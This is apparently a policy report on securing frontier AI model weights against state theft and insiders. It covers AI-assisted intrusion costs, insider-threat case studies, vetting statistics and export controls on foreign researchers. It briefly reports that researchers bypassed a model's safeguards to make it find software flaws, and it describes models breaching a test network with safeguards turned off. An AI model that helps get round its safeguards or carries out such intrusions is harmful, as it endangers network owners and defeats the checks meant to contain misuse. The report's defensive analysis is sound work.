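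The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The $168 also leaves out much of what a spy agency has to pay for, including getting that initial access, moving terabytes of data without being noticed, and obtaining a model without safeguards. A state that stole the weights of a strong hacking model would solve the last problem, so one theft could make the next one cheaper.

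Even so, $168 is less than the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its weakest class of attacker. Class 2's $10,000 budget would pay for about 60 runs.

Lowering the cost of each attempt can make a break-in much more likely. Suppose each attempt to break into a laboratory has a 2 percent chance of success. A human team that costs $100,000 per attempt can make ten attempts with $1 million, which gives it about an 18 percent chance of getting in at least once. At $168 each, the same money pays for almost 6,000 attempts, so the attacker is nearly certain to succeed if nobody notices the failures.

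Suppose each attempt also has a 20 percent chance of being noticed, and the defenders then shut the whole campaign down. The attacker's chance of success is only about 9 percent, however much money it has. If the defenders notice just 1 percent of attempts, the attacker's chance rises to about 67 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a state can start again in a different way after it is caught. But when attempts cost so little, a company's security depends much more on noticing them than on making each one expensive. The institute's test had no defenders, so we can learn little from it about how well a company would notice attempts.

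AI has less effect on attacks that go through people. A model can write a convincing message to an employee, but the employee still has to agree to help. But AI can make some of the technical work easier. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that encrypts what it stores.

Defenders can use the same models. A company could run an attack like the institute's against its own network every day for about $61,000 a year in model costs, and it could give the model source code and passwords that an outsider would have to find or steal. The bug hunters who used Claude against OpenAI were in effect doing this for OpenAI. Project Glasswing serves the same purpose for critical software.

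However, finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it in time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the average time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A company that installs security updates once a month used to be fairly safe but may now be exposed for weeks. Updates can also break software that people rely on, so companies can't install every one immediately. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more at a particular laboratory may depend on how fast its staff can make changes and whether it got access to the strongest models before attackers did.

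### Evidence that would change the picture

Supporters of commercial security would have to reconsider if a government or company confirmed that a state had taken frontier weights. An American developer could also find proof by comparing its own weights with those that Chinese companies publish for many of their models. A close match would be hard to explain without theft, because distillation produces a model with similar abilities but different weights. This comparison would not detect a theft if the state kept the stolen model for its own use.

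The Alfozan trial could also matter, but a conviction alone would show little about state involvement, since the jury only has to decide whether he recorded private conversations. Evidence that Saudi officials asked for the recordings would matter far more. It would also suggest that developers should worry about countries beyond the few with the strongest hackers, because a state can plant a microphone without a leading cyber program. If prosecutors offer no such evidence at trial, the case will look more like the ordinary insider threat that level 3 is meant to handle.

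People who want protection against states could reasonably worry less if outside investigators searched several laboratories thoroughly and found no sign of a state, which would be much better evidence than silence. If the search would uncover 70 percent of past thefts, finding none should lower a 30 percent estimate that a state had stolen a model to about 11 percent. The investigators would need access to the companies' internal systems, which Anthropic says RAND did not have for the assessments reported in December.

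Realistic test attacks would also be informative. The UK AI Security Institute could repeat its test with defenders on duty and without the accidental head start. Under NSPM-11, government hackers may also run exercises against companies that agree to them. If commercial defenses held up against teams with the people, time and tools of a class 4 attacker, the case for moving a laboratory into shielded rooms would be much weaker. If the teams stole the weights unnoticed, a company could no longer treat its lack of known thefts as a sign that its security works.

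## Whether insider threat programs work

An employee like Linwei Ding already has a login and a plausible reason to be on the company's network, both of which an outside hacker has to work for. An insider threat program is supposed to catch such people or limit the damage they can do. US agencies that handle classified information have to run one, and some of these programs have failed badly enough that investigators documented what went wrong. This record probably makes the programs look worse than they are, because investigators have nothing to examine when a program discourages a spy from applying. Still, it is some of the best evidence an AI company has about what to copy and what to avoid.

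### The parts of a program

Before giving a new employee access, the employer screens her by checking her identity, criminal record and past jobs, and perhaps her debts and foreign ties. She may be honest when she joins but run into trouble years later, so the employer repeats the checks (rescreening). Software also records what she does on company systems and looks for unusual behavior, such as downloading files from a project she doesn't work on. Colleagues may notice problems that software can't detect, such as a growing grudge, so the program gives them somewhere to report their concerns.

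Other measures limit what any employee can do, so they still help if the company has misjudged someone. The company can give fewer people access and require two people to approve sensitive actions. When someone leaves, it can close her accounts the same day, collect her devices and review what she copied in her last few weeks.

The SL5 Standard scales most of these measures to the sensitivity of the job. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. People at all five levels complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

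| Tier | Screening | Rescreening | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form | Every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Every 13 to 18 months | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Every 13 to 18 months | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and her references | Every 13 to 18 months | Also two-person approval and notice of travel |
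| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Same as SenL-4 | Every 13 months | Also special custodian procedures and restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with each tier. In the lowest tier, the company checks criminal records from time to time and audits accounts. In the highest, it closely monitors how custodians use restricted systems. A team from security, legal and human resources handles warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

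Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they doubt it would be enough against a top state. An employer can ask an applicant to list her foreign contacts, but it usually cannot find out whether one of them works for an intelligence service. The draft therefore leaves open whether companies will need the government's help with vetting. The Trump administration's June 2026 memorandum offers such help to companies that want it.

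Companies have started hiring people with experience in this work. Constantin, summarizing a *Financial Times* report, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These steps show that the companies take the problem seriously, but none has published evidence that its program catches anyone.

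Job applicants with false identities, which Anthropic reports encountering, are probably the easiest insider threat to stop. An employer can inspect documents in person, interview finalists face to face and call previous employers on numbers it has looked up itself. These checks should stop most people who are using someone else's name, but they do little to detect an engineer with a genuine identity and career who has agreed to work for a foreign intelligence service.

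### Five spies among 5,000 employees

Spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate test mostly flags loyal people. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and uses a test that catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the test flags four or five spies and about 250 loyal employees, so fewer than 2 percent of the people it flags are spies.

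The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph, or lie detector, measures reactions such as changes in heart rate while someone answers questions. Whoever sets up the test decides how strong a reaction counts as a fail, and the example compares a strict setting with a lenient one.

| Test | Spies caught | Loyal employees flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
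|---|---|---|---|
| Company test, 5,000 staff | 4.5 of 5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| Polygraph, strict, 10,000 staff | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, lenient, 10,000 staff | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strict setting flags about 1,600 people for investigation and still misses two spies, while the lenient setting flags only 41 but misses eight. The company test in the first row is much better than the polygraph at either setting. The polygraph figures also overstate its performance, because the National Research Council assumed more accuracy than the research supports.

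*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, measured accuracy using 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a staged crime. An examiner who asks whether someone took a file home yesterday is asking about a clear fact. In routine screening, the examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may worry about a careless remark from years ago. A trained spy may also be able to control the reactions that the polygraph measures.

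A polygraph can still be useful if people believe in it, because it may discourage some spies from applying and lead others to confess. But the National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real. It also warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions for employees who have passed. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

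Doctors deal with a similar problem by giving a second, more accurate test to patients who test positive on the first. If the company in the example gave its 254 suspects an equally accurate, independent second test, about 16 people would fail both, and four of them would be spies. But real tests are rarely independent, because someone who reacts strongly to being questioned may well fail twice. The National Research Council thought that combining methods should help in theory, but found no serious research on it.

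Monitoring software can raise many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong, because it checks every employee every day. If it wrongly flags one employee in a thousand each day, an organization with 5,000 employees and 250 working days a year will get about 1,250 false alarms annually. Investigators who have found nothing in the first thousand may check the next one less carefully.

### Guarding 50 posts

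Reducing the number of people with access can do more than improving the test. Suppose only 50 of the 5,000 employees have access to the weights, and the company chose them without knowing who the spies are. Each spy then has a 1 percent chance of being among the 50, and there is about a 95 percent chance that none of the five has access. To do as well by testing everyone, the company would need a test that catches 99 percent of spies. Its current test, which catches 90 percent, would miss at least one of the five about 41 percent of the time.

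The smaller group also makes the test more useful. Among 50 loyal people, the test wrongly flags two or three, so investigators have time to look into each case properly.

However, a foreign intelligence service will aim for those 50 posts rather than leave its agents' jobs to chance. If each of its five agents has a 10 percent chance of getting one, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 41 percent. The company can bring this back to about 5 percent by giving its 90 percent test to everyone it selects for those posts. Deep vetting therefore makes most sense for the few posts that a spy would want most, which is how the SL5 Standard uses it.

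The service could also wait and recruit someone who already holds one of the posts. It would then have only 50 people to research, all of whom would have passed the screening before they were approached. A company can make this harder by keeping the custodians' names private and staying in close touch with them, so that anyone who receives a threat or a suspicious offer is willing to report it.

After OpenAI found the hidden recorder, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers were calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls are easier to apply to model weights than to algorithmic insights, which many researchers need every day.

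### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the CIA. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016, in the largest data loss in the agency's history. The CIA did not notice the theft for a year. If a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Even afterwards, the CIA could only estimate that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

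The CIA already had an insider threat program, but it didn't properly cover the network where programmers built the tools. Nobody monitored what users did there. Users shared administrator passwords, which makes it hard to tell from a log who did what. The network had no effective controls on removable drives, and users could reach old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. The network still met all of the agency's requirements at the time.

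According to the CIA task force, the unit had prioritized building tools over securing its own systems, in a culture that favored creativity and collaboration. An AI laboratory could easily do the same. It might watch office laptops closely but give researchers more freedom on the machines where they train models, because monitoring would slow their work.

The CIA had also missed warning signs about people with access. Its medical, personnel and security offices and its line managers didn't always share what they knew, so nobody put the signs together.

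The final versions of the tools probably weren't stolen. They were in a better-protected folder called Gold, and the CIA task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it. WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions, although Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. This is unusually good evidence that stricter access works, because the same insider was on the same network at the same time and apparently didn't get Gold. The folder's size may also have helped, since several terabytes are harder to copy. That is still encouraging for AI companies, whose model weights are also very large files.

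### Snowden and the controls that followed

Edward Snowden, a contractor who managed computer systems at the NSA, removed about 1.5 million classified documents before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he had passed a background investigation and a polygraph years earlier. The only negative item in the investigation came from a person who advised against giving him access to secrets. The committee says he later misled colleagues to get their login credentials and used his administrator access to search their personal drives.

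The committee also says that Snowden's mass downloads began two weeks after he was reprimanded over an email argument with a manager. This part of its account needs some caution because its staff did not interview Snowden, his coworkers or his supervisors, and relied partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) notes that Snowden and other critics strongly deny the committee's conclusions, which play down his moral objections and emphasize workplace disputes.

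Even if the timing is right, an argument with a manager is a weak warning sign. Suppose one employee in ten has a serious dispute at work each year. A company with 5,000 employees would then have 500 such people. Even if the company had five spies and all of them were in that group, 99 percent of the group would be innocent. A dispute could be a good reason to talk to someone, or to check whether they have recently copied a lot of data, but it doesn't justify treating them as a suspect.

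Congress responded mainly by tightening personnel checks. As the Federation of American Scientists reported, the House committee argued that agencies might have prevented the leaks by continuously checking employees' backgrounds in government and public records. Nothing in the committee's later review suggests that such records would have exposed Snowden, whose email argument would not have appeared in a court file or credit report.

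The NSA focused more on controlling access. In June 2013 it began a program that grew to 40 security measures, and two years later it told Congress it had completed 34. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven of the 40 measures, the ones that mattered most for limiting what administrators like Snowden could do.

| Measure | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
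| New system of tiered access for administrators | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial |
| Second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partial |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable drives | Not effective |

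The NSA took privileged access away from some administrators who didn't need it, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) also describes, but it didn't effectively reduce the total number of people with such access. It may not have known the original number. Motherboard reported that when Snowden left, the agency had no reliable list of its privileged users or of the people allowed to use removable drives. An AI company that wants to limit access to 50 people should first find out how many have it now, including contractors and people who can grant themselves access.

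The physical controls also failed in practice. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks in supposedly secure rooms. The Department of Defense Inspector General traced the larger failures to the lack of a plan for implementing the measures and deciding when each was complete. These failures happened at an agency with great expertise and strong reasons to improve, so an AI company's own list of finished security measures is weak evidence that they work. Tests by outsiders, such as trying to open the racks, would be more informative.

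### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, pleaded guilty to leaking classified documents. His colleagues had noticed his behavior on several occasions before his arrest. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents.

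In the summer of 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence reports that he didn't need for his job. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down. On September 15, a colleague saw him copying something from an intelligence report onto a sticky note and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he destroyed it. At a briefing on October 25, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others, apparently using secret information. A superior ordered him to stop his research. On January 30, 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

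Members of the squadron told security officials only after the fourth incident, and they greatly played down the problem and left out the written records. The FBI arrested him on April 13. It believes he had been posting secrets to an online chat group for more than a year by then.

Three people who understood their duty to report the details deliberately didn't, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air Force Inspector General concluded that a proper report from any of them might have shortened the leak by several months.

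The software and the screening had worked no better. Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information, but the officials who approved his clearance didn't share it with his unit. He needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, and many in the unit assumed that anyone with access could read anything on it. His leaders even encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. At night he was one of three people in the building, sometimes alone for hours, and no system monitored what anyone printed.

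Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people over the leak, from a staff sergeant to a colonel. Punishment may persuade people to report the next case, but it could also make a supervisor more reluctant to admit that she missed earlier signs. The case is good evidence that colleagues can notice an insider, but they help only if they trust what will happen after they report him.

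A company can reduce the temptation by encrypting its files and not giving the key to the administrators who maintain the storage system, since they don't need it to keep the system running. Teixeira could then have done his whole job without seeing any intelligence reports.

### Evidence and custom

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of an insider threat program. A trial would be hard to run because an agency would have to leave some of its secrets less protected and then wait years for rare events that it might not detect. The evidence therefore comes mainly from cases and from reasoning about how each measure works.

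Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US Defense Department, collected many of these cases in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). Most of the people in her study had volunteered to spy instead of being recruited by a foreign service. Some had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, shortly before they started. Screening before hiring can't detect a decision someone makes ten years later, so these findings support staying in touch with employees after they join. However, Herbig could study only people whom investigators had identified. Professionally trained agents may be better at avoiding notice, which would make volunteers look more common than they are.

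Her findings give some support to rescreening, but the evidence for it is indirect. A records check may reveal a new debt or arrest, but it won't reveal a new grudge or a secret approach from a foreign service. Choosing 13 months instead of 18 seems mostly a matter of judgment.

Limiting access has better support, from the arithmetic and the survival of the Gold folder. Logging and monitoring are useful even when they fail to stop a theft. With a reliable log, the CIA could have found out within days what was missing and begun replacing the exposed tools. The log could also have improved its chances of detecting the theft before WikiLeaks published anything.

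Two-person rules make sense because most insiders work alone, but their strength depends on how a company assigns approvers. Suppose two of 50 custodians are spies. If one of them can choose who approves her request, she will choose the other, and the rule achieves nothing. If a computer picks the approver at random, she has a 1 in 49 chance of getting the other spy, and otherwise has to show her request to an honest colleague. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating these duties for this reason.

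The honest colleague also has to read the request. If he approves 50 a day and has never refused one, he may stop reading them. And if one person can obtain another's credentials, as the House committee says Snowden did, that person can both make a request and approve it. Splitting a cryptographic key between two people and storing each half on a separate physical device makes this much harder.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) mainly for organizations that guard nuclear materials. They warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire, and give the example of two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, who shot the Indian prime minister dead in 1984. They also warn against relying on background checks, and against assuming that staff follow security rules or that managers will recognize warning signs. Their examples don't show how often these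 failures happen.

Polygraph screening is the hardest of the common measures to justify as a way to find spies. Exit procedures are sensible and cheap, but they come late. Snowden told his supervisor that he needed time off for medical treatment and then flew to Hong Kong, so a review triggered by his resignation would have started after he had left. A company would do better to check large downloads whenever they happen. Organizations hold annual security training mostly out of custom. Inspectors consulted 199 people in Teixeira's unit and its parent wing, and 80 percent considered their training ineffective and wanted group discussions instead.

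### False suspicion and silence

An insider program also harms people who have done nothing wrong. In the example of 5,000 employees, about 250 loyal people come under suspicion. If the company suspends them all while it investigates, it loses a twentieth of its workforce, and some of those suspended may never get their old work back. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and drive away people with scarce skills. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or know that others think they are guilty.

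A company can reduce this harm by investigating quietly before it acts and limiting who learns that someone is under suspicion. It should also clear people explicitly when it finds nothing. It may still have to suspend access immediately if someone appears to be copying the weights, but an unusual login time rarely justifies that.

Heavy monitoring can also damage the trust that makes colleagues willing to report problems. An employee will hesitate to mention that a friend at work has been drinking or has money troubles if she expects the company to search his messages and end his career. She may speak up if the usual result is help, such as time off or a loan. This matters for security because someone with debts and nobody to turn to is easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

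The same program can discourage whistleblowers. An employee who collects documents about a safety failure and contacts a regulator may look much like a thief to monitoring software. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. A company needs to enforce its confidentiality rules, but other researchers may see only that colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, and keep their own concerns to themselves.

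The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence says that the law protected Edward Snowden and that he could have brought his concerns to Congress. Snowden says that he would have faced retaliation. Whichever is right, a reporting channel can't prevent a leak if the potential leaker doesn't believe the channel is safe to use.

Companies need whistleblowers for their own security too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some former employees said they were not surprised that the recorder was found. If an insider program frightened such people into silence, the company would lose some of its best information about its own weaknesses. To help avoid this, someone outside the security team with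 no stake in the complaint could decide whether an employee who contacted a regulator was reporting a problem or stealing secrets.

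## What vetting foreign researchers costs

The US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so the agencies and contractors that do classified work recruit mostly Americans. AI companies have hired from all over the world, and one that adopted the government's rule would lose many of its researchers, including some who built the models it wanted to protect.

### How much of the field comes from abroad

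CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used papers from 2010 to 2021 to identify 217 leading AI researchers in the United States. Seventy percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 50 of the 217 came from China. But about three-quarters held university posts when they published this work, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022. The figures therefore describe senior academics better than the staff of a frontier AI lab.

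The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among top researchers at US institutions, the share with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. In 2022, 37 percent had a first degree from an American university.

The companies don't publish such figures for their own staff, although Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. The published percentages overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. A professor who was born in China and became a US citizen in 2005 counts toward CSET's 70 percent but is not legally a foreigner. Export rules don't normally treat green card holders as foreign persons either.

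### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. What happened next is disputed. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the warning came unexpectedly, with a 90-minute deadline.

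On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same flaws.

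A second letter, on June 26, let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, although the two models share the same weights. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned the next day.

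The dispute was about what customers could get the model to do, and the order affected Anthropic's staff only because it was written in terms of nationality. Nothing in the public account suggests that the government suspected an employee. The case offers little evidence about whether foreign researchers are a risk, but it shows how suddenly such a rule can stop their work.

The direct loss from a short suspension is fairly small. If a third of a laboratory's researchers could do nothing for two weeks, the laboratory would lose about five days of its total research time. It would lose much more if some of them left, or if others decided not to come.

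Competitors worried that they would be next. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a message from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling staff that the company had argued to the government that American leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The competitors had some reason to worry, because officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether.

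### Exports that never leave the building

The order applied to Anthropic's staff through the deemed export rule, under which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas therefore needs a license to show a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in her office if sending the design to India would require one. Chip makers, aerospace companies and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

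Applying it to the use of an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

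The number of jobs affected by vetting depends on what the law counts as controlled technology. If only weights and source code count, a company could perhaps limit vetting to a few dozen jobs, but if using the model counts too, vetting affects almost everyone at the company.

Export controls can also apply to a model's answers even when they don't apply to the model itself. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive information that she would need a license to see. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* therefore recommends that laboratories log what people ask internal models and what the models answer. A log of opened files would not include information that a model generates in response to a question.

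### Passports or contacts

The same article proposes that companies vet people by their contacts, their conduct and the access their job gives them, instead of excluding them by nationality. It borrows from the US rules on defense exports. Under one provision, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled material, and an employer can screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties.

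Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would need something close to a government clearance, including questions about money and foreign influence. These levels follow the same logic as the staff tiers in the SL5 Standard.

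Four imaginary employees show how the two approaches differ.

| Employee | Exclusion of foreign nationals | Vetting by contacts, conduct and access |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, close family all in California, works on a public product | Barred | Basic checks, then normal work |
| French citizen, runs weapons-related tests | Barred | Review of foreign contacts, perhaps a license |
| US citizen born in China, parents and a business in Shanghai, can move the weights | Admitted | Deep review, perhaps a different job |
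| US citizen born in Ohio, large debts, can move the weights | Admitted | Deep review, including finances |

Excluding researchers by citizenship is easy to carry out and hard to argue with, because a passport is easy to check. But it misses many insiders who spy or leak secrets, including citizens such as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who were both American. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, of whom 500 are Chinese citizens, and that a Chinese citizen is ten times as likely as anyone else to be a spy, at 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000. We would then expect two or three spies among the Chinese citizens and about two among everyone else. Excluding all 500 would remove only about half of the expected spies, along with nearly 500 honest people. Foreign services could also put more effort into recruiting the people who remained.

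However, reviewing contacts may have much the same effect as a nationality rule. The defense provision counts continuing contact with a country's nationals as a warning sign, and almost every immigrant phones her parents. If a cautious security officer treats those calls as disqualifying, the review excludes almost everyone a nationality rule would and takes more paperwork. Vetting by contacts keeps its advantage only if the officer can tell ordinary family ties from unusual ones and can respond to a worrying tie without taking away the job.

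### Why good vetting is hard to do

California law complicates deep background checks, and most frontier laboratories have their headquarters there. If a company hires an outside investigator to look into an applicant's background, it must tell her in writing what the investigation covers and get her written permission. She can also ask for a copy of the report, so a spy could learn what the investigator had found and missed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

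The law also protects honest applicants. An investigator who searches Chinese records for someone with a common name could easily confuse two people, and the applicant may be the only one who can spot the mistake.

A company that does the research itself avoids some of these duties, but it has no intelligence files. It can confirm a degree and search for an undisclosed post at a Chinese university, but to do much more it would need the vetting help that NSPM-11 offers. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would solve the problem Lyons described, but an employee would have little chance of contesting a recommendation based on evidence she couldn't see. The article also proposes that Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

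Even an employee who passes vetting may need a license. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep her away from the controlled work until a decision is made. Agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide or escalate the case, and time spent waiting for information may not count. An AI research project can easily be over by then. Exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers China, the largest source of elite foreign-trained researchers. For defense technology, the policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore proposes keeping some employees out of weapons-related tests but letting them continue to use the models.

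### What suspicion does to scientists

The best evidence on how researchers react to suspicion comes from outside AI companies. In late 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program against Chinese theft of American technology. The South China Morning Post reported that investigators looked into at least 150 scientists and that prosecutors charged about two dozen. Many of the cases collapsed. According to Physics World, the department closed the program in February 2022, citing a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

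*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to track when Chinese-born scientists left the United States. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research center on China's economy, departures rose by 75 percent after the program began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. This method measures actual moves, but comparing the years before and after 2018 can't separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of visa restrictions, the pandemic or better jobs in China.

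Xie and colleagues also surveyed more than 1,300 academics of Chinese descent. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the country, and 45 percent were avoiding applying for federal grants. A survey can detect such caution, which barely shows up in publication records. But worried people may be more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never go.

Few leading Chinese-origin AI researchers seem to have left the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had gone to China. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, and in a sample of 100, 87 is not clearly different from that rate. The sample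 also leaves out anyone who had not yet arrived in 2019.

Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. US agencies now accuse Moonshot of distilling American models. The paper doesn't say that suspicion drove him away, and he may simply have wanted to start a company at home.

Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about researchers who never come to the US. At NeurIPS, the share of top researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the US share fell from 59 to 42 percent. But Chinese graduates became a larger share of researchers at US institutions in the same years, so the China Initiative did not visibly stop them from coming. China was also training many more researchers, which would produce much of this pattern even without prosecutions.

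Researchers may also leave a company over its executives' public statements, even if it has banned no one. Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). This is one person's account, and he stayed in the United States.

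Suspicion can also reduce the output of scientists who stay. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. It compares scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to scientists whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group published fewer life-science papers and its work had less impact. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, though the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. In 12 interviews, most scientists said the investigations had hurt their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years.

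The closest parallel to a guarded AI laboratory is Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. In 1999 it fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist and American citizen whom investigators suspected of spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted data. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

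In 2000, Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, and there were reports of fewer Asian applicants. The reports are consistent with a single case, Wen Ho Lee's, damaging recruitment. But it's unclear how much of the decline the case caused, because the laboratories were also introducing polygraphs and technology companies were hiring heavily. Lee was suspected even though he was a US citizen, so a company that limits only foreign nationals may still frighten Americans who share their ancestry.

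### Relatives at home

The best argument for considering nationality is that a state can pressure an honest person through her family. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and a researcher's parents may live where Chinese police can reach them. In 2023, for example, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official to return from New Jersey. The people behind it had flown his elderly father from China to pass on a threat that the family would suffer if he refused.

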